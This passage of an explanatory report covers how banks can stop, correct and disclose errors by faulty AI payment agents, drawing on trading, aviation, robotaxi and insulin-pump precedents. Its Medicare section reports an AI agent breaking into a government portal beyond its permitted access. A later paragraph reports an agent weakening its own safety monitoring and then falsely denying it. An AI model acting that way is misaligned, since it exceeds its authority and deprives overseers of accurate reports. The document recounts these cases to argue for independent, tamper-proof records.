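| AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days or less | Postponed with the high-risk rules |

An agent that reveals one customer's data to another can also trigger data protection duties, with their own deadlines and recipients.

### Before or after the correction

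An early notice stops customers from making the problem worse, for example by returning money that the bank is about to take back itself. But it may be wrong, because at 09:50 the bank knows that its payments outnumber its orders but does not yet know which customers paid twice.

The bank can start with what it knows. It puts a short message in the app for the customers who have ordered a payment since 09:00, leaving everyone else alone:

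> Some payments we sent between 09:00 and 09:40 today went out twice. We have stopped the system that sent them and are checking every payment. If you see the same payment twice, please don't pay again or ask for the money back yourself. We will correct it. We don't know the cause yet. We will update this message by 13:00, even if we are still looking.

Promising an update at a set time matters when the cause is unknown, because customers who know when to look again have less reason to phone. The bank should avoid guessing at the cause. If it blames a slow network at 10:00 and its own agent at 15:00, customers may also doubt the refund. It should also avoid unchecked reassurances, such as a statement that the fault exposed no personal data.

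Once a program has matched payments to orders, the bank can write to each payer individually. When to notify recipients depends on whether the bank needs their consent. If the bank can lawfully reverse an in-house transfer without consent, it should notify the recipient as it posts the reversal, because an earlier warning would give a dishonest recipient time to withdraw the money. If it needs consent, it has to notify the recipient before reversing the transfer.

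### Individual messages and public notices

On 26 January 2026, cash machines run by OTP Bank, which has Hungary's largest cash machine network, wrongly charged some cardholders a usage fee. In a public notice quoted by Infostart (2026), the bank blamed a technical problem, said the system was working again, promised to return the fees automatically and apologised. Nothing in the notice suggests that an AI agent was involved, but the refund is a good model for correcting an agent's errors because customers did not have to notice the fee or ask for it back.

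A public notice was reasonable there because anyone who withdrew cash that day might have wondered about a fee. It also reaches affected customers before the bank has identified them all. For the 240 duplicates, a public notice would mostly reach people whose payments were correct, and it would give fraudsters a believable story for fake refund messages. Individual messages are better, with a short public statement ready in case journalists ask or the number of affected customers turns out to be much larger.

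### Automatic refunds and claim forms

Some firms write to customers and ask them to claim their money. *Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013), published by the FCA, reports a field trial of such letters. A financial firm wrote to just under 200,000 former customers about failings in how it had sold a product. Anyone who felt misled could phone for a refund, which averaged £21.

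The researchers varied seven features of the mailing, such as the envelope, the wording and the signature. For each feature, they randomly assigned each customer the firm's version or a new one, which produced 128 combinations. The firm's original letter drew a response from 1.5% of customers, and the best combination drew a response from 11.9%.

Clearer bullet points at the top helped most, adding almost four percentage points to the response rate on their own. Cutting the text by 40% added 1.4 points, and so did a sentence explaining that a claim would take five minutes. A reminder also helped, especially when it went out after three weeks rather than later. The regulator's logo made no difference to the response rate, and the chief executive's signature slightly reduced it.

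The best letter got about eight times the response rate of the original, but 88% of customers still didn't respond. Some of them had already received a refund, some were probably content with the sale, and the firm may have had old addresses for others, so 88% isn't the share who lost money they were owed.

Later trials show that the response to a letter depends heavily on the circumstances. *Full disclosure* (Smart, 2016) describes letters to 5,589 people who had left their cash in a machine, been charged for it anyway and since closed their accounts. They were owed £95 on average, and 50.8% claimed it. New bullet points did not increase claims, but they prompted more people to contact the firm, many of whom suspected a scam. *Addressing redress letters* (Adams, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of four redesigned letters on 31,774 customers who might have received unsuitable investment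 advice. None produced a higher response rate than the firm's own letter, which 67% of recipients answered.

The table applies the first two trials to the 240 payers, as if each had to claim $150.

| If payers responded like customers who received | Share claiming | Payers left without a refund | Money not returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's 2013 letter | 1.5% | 236 | $35,400 |
| The best 2013 letter | 11.9% | 211 | $31,650 |
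| The letters about uncollected cash | 50.8% | 118 | $17,700 |

Current customers who lost $150 that morning would surely respond more often than this, but the bank has no reason to make them file claims. It knows who paid twice, how much and from which account, so it can refund them all without a form. A claim form makes sense only when the bank lacks information it needs, such as a former customer's new account number.

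The duplicates may also have caused losses that the bank can't see, such as a late fee from a shop, so the bank has to ask customers about them. The 2013 trial suggests putting the question in a clear line near the top of the notice, explaining how little time a claim takes and sending a reminder after three weeks.

### The Medicare portal

OTP caused the error, held the affected accounts and could repair the damage on its own. When an agent acts on somebody else's system, the people affected may depend on the agent's operator to tell them about an error.

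In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
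|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
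| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident, nine days after the email |

Nobody noticed the breach for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then took at least 29 more to report it. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from 18 June, the US date of the breach. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's systems had not detected the breach either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

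The email was fairly good. OpenAI explained how the model got in, what it read and that it created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, which is more careful than a flat denial, and offered to share its evidence. But the email came late and went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and that, as a minister admitted, often received hoaxes.

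Staged reports, as DORA requires, would have been better, although the law doesn't cover OpenAI's research. A short first notice in August could have let the agency start closing the hole while OpenAI checked the details.

A bank could end up in the agency's position if a customer's outside agent misuses the bank's systems, because the agent's provider may discover the misuse first and write to whatever address it can find. The bank should publish an address for such reports and have staff monitor it day and night. If it offers outside agents an official connection, it can require their providers to report faults within a day of finding them.

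### Where the facts should come from

The bank should not rely on the payment agent's account when it tells customers and regulators what happened. The agent's log counts every timeout as a failed payment, so a bank that relied on its account would tell 240 people that nothing was wrong. This could happen without any deception by the agent, but deception is also possible. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

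Each fact in a notice or report should therefore come from a record that the agent cannot change:

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Which payments went out, when and for how much | The payment system's records |
| What each customer ordered | The original orders, stored before the agent handles them |
| When read-only mode began and what the bank refused afterwards | The gateway's log |
| Whether the agent opened other customers' records | The access logs of the customer database |
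| Who has received a refund | The bank's ledger |

The bank copies these records to separate storage before it repairs or restarts anything. An ordinary program can then insert each customer's payments and times into a template, and a person checks a sample before the messages go out. An AI model could help simplify or translate the template, but it should not supply the figures.

The agent's log helps staff find the cause, but the bank should report a root cause to the regulator only after it has reproduced the fault.

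### What a good notice contains

A genuine notice can look like a scam because fraudsters also write to people about unexpected refunds. *Motor finance redress scheme firm-led communications* (Belton, Human and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with, or surveys of, 51 UK consumers about draft compensation letters. People trusted letters that included accurate details of their own agreement, did not ask for more personal information and gave them a way to check that the letter was real. Headings such as "FOR ACTION" got their attention but made some doubt that it was real. Participants knew the study was for the FCA, so they may have been more trusting than people who receive such a letter unexpectedly.

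The table lists what a notice needs and compares it with OTP's, as Infostart quotes it.

| A good notice covers | OTP's public notice |
|---|---|
| What went wrong and when | Yes |
| Whether the fault has stopped | Yes |
| How much money is involved for this customer | No, and a public notice can't |
| What the bank has done or will do | Yes, an automatic refund |
| When the money arrives | No |
| Whether the customer has to do anything | Only by implication |
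| How to claim for further losses | No |
| How to check that the notice is real | No |
| An apology | Yes |

For the customer whose rent went out twice, the bank might write:

> **We sent your rent twice and have returned the extra $150.** On Monday 2 November at 09:10 we sent the $150 you asked us to pay to Oak Street Lettings, and at 09:12 we sent it again by mistake. At 11:00 we put the second $150 back in your account. Your rent is paid, and you don't need to do anything. An AI agent that sends payments for us treated a slow reply as a failed payment and tried again. We are responsible for this and we are sorry. The agent can't send payments while we repair it. We are refunding any fee we charged because your balance was too low. If another company charged you a fee or you lost money in some other way, you can tell us in about five minutes and we will look into it. You can check this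 message by logging in to our app as usual or calling the number on your card. We will never ask for your password or ask you to move money because of this mistake.

The bank should explain the cause in this notice only after confirming it. Until then, the paragraph that would give the cause should contain only the apology, a statement that the agent has stopped and the date of the next update.

The recipient needs a different message, because from his side the bank is taking money away. If he banks with the same bank and still has the money, it might write:

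> **We have taken back a duplicate payment**
>
> On Monday 2 November you received $150 from J. Miller at 09:10 and another $150 at 09:12. The second payment was our mistake, not hers, and we took it back out of your account at 11:00. The first $150 is yours. You don't need to send any money back. If you think J. Miller owed you both payments, or if our correction caused you a fee or a declined payment, you can reply in our app or call the number on your card. We are sorry for the trouble.

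Inviting the recipient to dispute the correction gives the bank a chance to learn about an old debt before it becomes a legal claim. The message should not reveal anything else about the payer, such as her balance or other payments.

If the recipient has already spent the money, the bank can't use the same text. It should ask him to repay, offer instalments without fees and make clear that it won't take the money without his agreement. If he banks elsewhere, the request should go through his own bank, so that it appears in an app he already trusts. Fraudsters often ask people to return an overpayment to an unfamiliar account, so he would be right to ignore such a request from a stranger.

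## How automated trading is stopped, corrected and reported

Few rules deal specifically with faulty AI agents at banks, but stockbrokers and exchanges have worked under rules for faulty automated systems for more than a decade. These rules cover stopping the system, cancelling its trades and telling the people affected. They developed partly in response to a broker's failure in 2012.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

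Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The account below follows *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme that began that morning. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was filled, and did not retest Power Peg.

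In the days before the launch, a technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the flag triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept buying and selling for customers whose orders had already been filled.

In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares, while handling 212 customer orders. This left it with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their value. Early news reports put the loss at $440 million.

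From 8:01 until the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were completely filled, but the router never received that information. Most of the 45 minutes therefore count in the exposure formula as time to stop rather than time to detect.

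Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way.

### Why most of the trades stood

Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC held to the existing rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the opening price (*Latest Market Glitch Shows 'Trading Out of Control'*, 2012). One was Wizzard Software, which rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*.

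The 30% limit dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Exchanges then cancelled trades 60% or more away from earlier prices. The chairman of the SEC later said the process for choosing that cut-off had been "neither clear nor transparent". From September 2010, the rules set the cut-off at 30% for any event involving 20 or more stocks.

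Before that, officials had more discretion. About ten years before the 2012 failure, Knight mistakenly sold 1 million of its own shares and officials agreed to void the trades, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced in *Knight's $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012).

The fixed rule nearly ruined Knight, but it protected the firms on the other side of its trades, because they could know in advance which trades would stand. Suppose a dealer sold Knight 1,000 shares at $21 and immediately bought replacements at $20.80. If the exchange had cancelled the first trade two hours later, when the price was $20, the dealer would have been left with 1,000 unwanted shares and an $800 loss.

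### Rules on stopping

Knight's was the SEC's first case under the market access rule, and it paid $12 million to settle (SEC, 2013). The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block certain orders before they leave, including those that:

- exceed a preset credit or capital limit;
- fall outside set limits on price or size;
- appear to be duplicates.

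The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight had several controls on orders entering the router but too few on orders leaving it, and the SEC noted that Knight could have compared the two. The SEC also criticised Knight for responding narrowly to earlier failures. In October 2011 a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

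The EU has required trading firms to have a kill switch since January 2018. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not need a single button, but that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

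Knight's staff had to cut off its router as well as cancel unexecuted orders, because the router would otherwise have sent new orders within a second.

A firm's own kill switch may fail along with its other systems, so EU exchanges must have one too. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member cannot do so itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. After Knight's failure, an industry group proposed a similar switch for US exchanges that would halt a broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold (Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*).

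### Rules on undoing

US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade if its price is far enough from a reference price, usually the price of the previous trade. The table gives the thresholds in the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, a US stock exchange.

| Reference price or type of event | Regular hours, if the stock has no price bands | Before or after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
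| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a stock last traded at $40 before the market opened, the exchange would normally cancel a purchase at $44 but let one at $43.90 stand. A broker has 30 minutes after the trade to ask for a review. The exchange usually decides within another 30 minutes, and no later than the start of regular trading the next day. Either side then has 30 minutes to appeal, and a broker that loses the appeal pays $500.

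During regular hours, price bands now limit how far most stocks can trade from their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best quotes stay at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses. NYSE argued in a filing that the bands offer better protection than cancellation because they prevent bad trades (Federal Register, 2022). Exchanges therefore stopped reviewing most trades inside the bands. They still review trades made when the bands were unavailable and trades that a fault at the exchange let through outside the bands.

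The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) has since approved price bands for overnight trading. The bands are set 20% beyond the day's reference prices and are due to start on 6 December 2026.

These rules would not correct many of the mistakes an AI agent might make when trading for a retail investor. Suppose a customer asks for 10 shares at $50 and the agent buys 100. The price is correct, so the exchange lets the trade stand. The broker can correct the mistake only by selling the extra 90 shares at the current price, which would lose $90 if the price had fallen to $49.

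### Rules on telling

After Knight's failure, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, asked her staff to propose a rule on the reliability of exchanges' systems, according to Financial Planning's *SEC to Propose Rule on Systems Integrity, Schapiro Says*. The SEC adopted the resulting rule, Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), in 2014. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies and some other trading venues, but not ordinary brokers, so it would not have required Knight to report anything.

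An exchange must notify the SEC as soon as responsible staff have reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant system failure has occurred. It must follow up in writing within 24 hours and send updates until it has resolved the problem. It must also promptly notify the members it believes the failure affected, explaining which system failed and what happened. Later, it must tell them how many firms the failure may have affected and how the repair is going.

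Both duties depend on staff noticing the failure, so the regulation also requires exchanges to monitor their systems. That requirement was the central issue in NYSE's January 2023 failure.

### The New York Stock Exchange, 24 January 2023

NYSE normally opens trading in each of its listed stocks with an auction that sets a fair first price. On 24 January 2023 it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 stocks. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) explains how a mistake the evening before caused this.

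Staff had switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they finished, they mistakenly sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check then failed, partly because the backup was still running, but staff marked it as resolved without fully investigating. Overnight, the backup sent empty quotes for the 2,824 stocks to the shared market data feed. The main system treated these quotes as a sign that the auctions had already happened.

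Staff discovered at 1:48 that both systems were running, so they shut down the backup and restarted the main system. The restart erased the false information from the main system, but the system then reloaded it from the component that supplied its market data. A bank could make the same mistake when it restarts an AI agent if the agent's false information is also stored in shared memory or in another program's records.

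| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:30 | Trading opens without the 2,824 auctions, and 84 stocks soon pause |
| 9:48 | NYSE publishes "STATUS: NORMAL" |
| 9:50 | An SEC representative contacts NYSE, which attributes the pauses to a client's quotes |
| 10:09 | Staff find that auctions are missing |
| 10:15 | The chief operating officer declares a reportable event |
| 10:19 | NYSE calls the SEC |
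| 10:21 | NYSE tells its members |
| 10:53 | Staff still do not know how many stocks the failure affected |

NYSE took 39 minutes to find the fault, then told its members within 12 minutes. Staff had been monitoring whether each stock was open for trading, not whether its auction had taken place. In March 2026, the SEC fined NYSE $9 million for this gap in monitoring and for breaking the exchange's own rule on auctions. NYSE settled without admitting or denying the findings.

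NYSE cancelled 4,341 trades in 251 stocks, most of them the same day, according to Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). It cancelled trades made before the price bands arrived and at prices further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed. It let another 1,369 or so trades stand but marked them as aberrant, which excluded them from the day's official high and low prices.

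A broker that lost money on a trade that stood could file a claim. NYSE (2022) explains in a memo to members that only member firms can claim, and that they must give notice by the next morning's opening and file in writing within three business days. NYSE also considers whether the firm tried to limit its loss. An investor who is not a member therefore depends on a broker to claim in time and pass on the money.

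NYSE sets aside $500,000 a month for such claims, but it eventually paid over $5.77 million. It fully covered losses on orders that had reached its own systems but refused claims for trades on other exchanges, even when its wrong prices had triggered those trades. Three firms said this covered only about 60% of their claims, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE Plans to Pay in Full 60% of Claims Submitted After Glitch* (2023).

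Suppose two investors each sold 100 shares of a $50 stock for $48 that morning, and the band for that stock was 5%. Both prices were within the band, so neither trade was cancelled, and each investor lost $200. If one order went to NYSE and the other to a different exchange, only the broker for the NYSE order could recover the money.

### What a bank can take from this

The most useful precedent is the check on orders as they leave. Knight had no check that compared the router's outgoing orders with the incoming ones, and a bank can use its gateway to make the same comparison for payments. Knight's attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers, which is another reason to disconnect a faulty agent before looking for the cause.

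A bank dealing with an outside agent is in a position like the exchange's. It can cancel duplicate pending orders and set a volume at which it cuts the agent off.

Banks can also copy the fixed criteria for cancelling trades, though they need a different test. A price threshold works for shares because a computer can measure how far a trade is from a reference price. A $150 rent payment has no reference price, so the test has to compare payments with orders. The Danish scheme for automatic recalls shows that banks can agree on such criteria in advance.

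The trading rules' short deadlines would not suit bank customers. Brokers can ask for a review within 30 minutes because their staff and software watch trades all day, but a customer may not check her bank account until the weekend.

A faulty agent at a bank may also produce no signal as visible as a share price. Trading in 84 stocks paused within moments of the missed auctions, yet NYSE's staff misread the cause for more than half an hour. If an agent wrongly refunds fees or charges the wrong customers, no price moves and no trading pauses, so the bank has to find the fault by reconciling its records.

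Trades are also easier to undo than payments between banks. An exchange records both sides of a trade and can void both with one decision, usually before money or shares have changed hands, because US share trades settle on the next business day. A bank sees both sides of a transfer only when both customers are its own. NYSE faced a similar limit when its wrong prices caused losses on other exchanges, because it could not cancel trades made there. It did not compensate the investors on those exchanges.

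## Safe states in aircraft, spacecraft, driverless cars and insulin pumps

When a broker cuts off a faulty trading system, it may lose money, but nobody is in physical danger. Stopping some other machines can endanger people. Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping it after a fault leaves people out of danger. In a train's air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so the train stops if a hose bursts. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, at least at a reduced level, because stopping is dangerous. An airliner at 35,000 feet can't switch off its flight controls while someone looks for the fault.

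A safe state is the condition a system moves into after a fault. Aircraft, spacecraft, driverless cars and insulin pumps all have one, and in each case it has failed in ways that matter to a bank planning to restrict an AI agent.

### Aircraft: Airbus control laws

On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The rules for turning commands into movements are called control laws. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. If the computers lose data they need, they switch to a simpler law.

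| Law | What the sidestick does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands how sharply the aircraft pitches and rolls | Limits on pitch, bank, speed and structural load, and the pilot can't stall the aircraft |
| Alternate | Works as before for pitch, but in one version moves the roll controls directly | Fewer limits, and a stall warning instead of stall protection |
| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | No limits, only the stall warning |

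The aircraft has three speed measurements, and the computers normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the other two. If those two disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate law. A fall of more than 30 knots in one second also triggers the change. The aircraft stays in the air, but the pilots have to fly it with less help.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes, and at 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this as the system reacting as designed.

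The captain was resting, and two copilots were in charge. Within about ten seconds, one of them announced the loss of the speed readings and the change of control law. The other, who was flying, pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. About a minute after the failure, all three speed displays matched again, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

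The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, so the BEA could only offer likely reasons why they didn't act on it. The pilot flying may not have understood what alternate law meant, and may have held the common belief that this aircraft could not stall. The screens listed the consequences of the fault, such as the lost autopilot, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The alternate law message read "PROT LOST", although some protections remain in that law. Another alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have drowned out everything else.

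The stall warning also misled the crew. When the measured speed is below 60 knots, the computers treat readings of the wing's angle as invalid and the warning stops. It therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

A bank's monitoring can have the same flaw. If the payment system stops sending records, a screen that counts duplicates may show zero, and staff may take that as good news. The screen should show that it has no data.

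The copilots had trained for stalls only at low altitude, where the margins are wider. All three pilots had practised handling a loss of speed readings in a simulator within the previous year or so, but they knew the scenario in advance, so they had no practice at being surprised. Planned drills at a bank have the same weakness.

### Spacecraft: safe mode

An uncrewed spacecraft can usually wait for engineers to deal with a problem. In safe mode it stops its scientific work, keeps itself powered and at a steady temperature, and contacts Earth for instructions. Its software enters this mode by itself when it detects a serious problem, because a radio signal may take hours to reach the engineers.

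On 4 July 2015, the New Horizons probe was ten days from Pluto when controllers lost contact with it for 81 minutes. According to NASA, the probe's autopilot detected a problem, switched from the main computer to the backup, entered safe mode and had the backup contact Earth. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reported that two demanding tasks running at once had overloaded the main computer.

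A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach the probe, so engineers waited nine hours to see the result of each command. Astronomy's *NASA's New Horizons to return to normal science operations after spacecraft anomaly* (2015) reported that they still planned to resume observations on 7 July and fly by on 14 July as scheduled. The flyby went ahead on time. Gizmodo's *The New Horizon's Holiday Glitch was More Fear-Inducing Than We Realized* (2015) noted that the incident was the first real test of the backup computer. The computer worked, but the test came just ten days before a flyby that could not be repeated.

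Stopping to wait for Earth would have been the wrong response on 14 July, because the probe could not turn round and pass Pluto again. For the days around the flyby, the team set the software to recover from a fault and carry on with the planned observations. The probe was close to fail-safe in June and fail-operational in mid-July, and many bank functions change in the same way as a deadline approaches.

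Operators can also make a failure worse after a system enters a safe mode. In June 1998 the solar observatory SOHO entered an emergency mode, and ground staff switched off a working gyroscope because they misjudged which one was faulty. The spacecraft spun out of control, and engineers did not recover it until September. New York Stock Exchange staff made a comparable mistake in 2023, when they sent shutdown commands to the wrong system.

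### Driverless cars: the minimal risk condition

A driverless car's safe state is the minimal risk condition. The industry standard SAE J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. Remote staff then take over by video link, and a crew may come to move the car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the name is misleading, because the standard doesn't require the risk to be the lowest possible.

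Koopman reconstructed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving an empty car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human driver in the next lane hits a pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
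| 1.8 | The car stops with her underneath, then at once begins to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers a reduced mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her 20 feet |

The car dragged her while pulling over, which was its safety response. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which clearing the lane would have been sensible, and it waited only a twentieth of a second before acting. If the wheel had not spun, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

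Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath, and that waiting briefly for remote staff justifies blocking the lane. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put in similar cases, according to Fortune (2023).

Automatic recovery from a payment fault carries the same risk, which is another reason for the software to check what happened to the first payment before sending more money.

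### What Cruise told its regulators

The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, saw the collision and the dragging almost immediately, but they described a minor collision. Cruise's response team rated it minor 20 minutes after the crash and upgraded it after two hours. A clear internal message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath came at 3:45 the next morning.

By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. Its early messages to some regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting her, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports due to the federal road safety agency one day and ten days after the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise included the dragging in its 30-day report on 2 November.

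How far Cruise meant to mislead anyone remains in dispute. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to Cruise's summary, the firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. Staff played, or tried to play, a full video in the meetings but did not point out the dragging aloud, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. Smith (2024), a law professor, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

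Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman considers the incomplete disclosure, more than the crash, the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service.

"The car stopped after hitting her" was true and badly misleading. A bank could make the same mistake by telling its supervisor that it stopped the payment agent at 09:40, without mentioning that a scheduling system sent 30 of the agent's retries at 10:00. In its first report, the bank should give the time the harm ended or state plainly that it doesn't know yet.

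After the crash, Cruise kept its other cars on the road for three weeks, and its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. All 950 cars could have failed in the same way. When one of a bank's agents fails, the bank should assume that every agent running the same software has the same fault until a test shows otherwise.

### When stopping blocks the road

Critics had complained that Cruise's cars stopped and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects that these complaints encouraged the hasty pull-over. The complaints were fair, because a stopped car is safe in a parking space but dangerous in the middle lane of a fast road.

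On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan after what police called a system malfunction. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one passenger whose screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out unaided. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that the doors opened, but some people were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police. Police reported no injuries.

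The five-minute promise might have been reasonable for one car. But if the company has ten crews and each needs 20 minutes to reach and move a car, clearing a hundred stopped cars would take 200 minutes.

Waymo, Google's sister company, had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the cars correctly treated each dark junction as a four-way stop, but many then stayed stopped. Waymo suspended its service and later explained that the cars had sent remote staff more requests for confirmation than the staff could answer promptly. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the same city in July 2026.

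In all these cases, a response designed for one car broke down when many cars needed it at once. A bank's agents can also fail together. If each one passes its work to a person whenever it is unsure, the bank needs enough staff to take over from all of them at the same time.

### Insulin pumps: a preset dose

An insulin pump can harm its user by giving too much insulin or none. Too much can make the user lose consciousness. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin of their own, so they can become seriously ill within hours if the pump gives none.

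In automated mode, the software in Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every five minutes. When it loses contact with the sensor, it switches to "Automated: Limited" and gives only a steady background dose, according to Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology*, a summary of the product's regulatory clearance. The user then takes over the decisions that need a glucose reading. Insulet's guide describes an alarm that sounds after 20 minutes without readings and repeats every five minutes, up to five times. The app also shows in-range readings in different colours in automated and manual modes.

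The background dose is a good fallback because it doesn't depend on the part that failed. Tandem, another manufacturer, relied on the same principle in a recall. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes software that could misjudge glucose trends around a gap in the sensor's data and give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to switch off automated dosing and let the pump follow their preset profile while the company repaired the software. A bank does something similar when it replaces an agent with a plain payment form.

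Tandem's later recalls involve pumps that stopped delivering insulin when they should have continued. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) explains that the pump's software could wrongly detect a fault in the motor that makes it vibrate for alerts. The pump then stopped all insulin delivery and disconnected from the sensor and the phone app. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025, and the recall covered more than 17,700 devices, according to MedTech Dive. A second FDA notice, also titled *Insulin Pump Correction*, concerns another Tandem model, in which faulty speaker wiring could stop insulin delivery.

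A far more serious recall, in November 2026, involved some Tandem Mobi pumps that detected blockages that did not exist and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. This response makes sense for a real blockage, when the insulin isn't getting through anyway, but it causes harm when the blockage is false, especially if the user is asleep.

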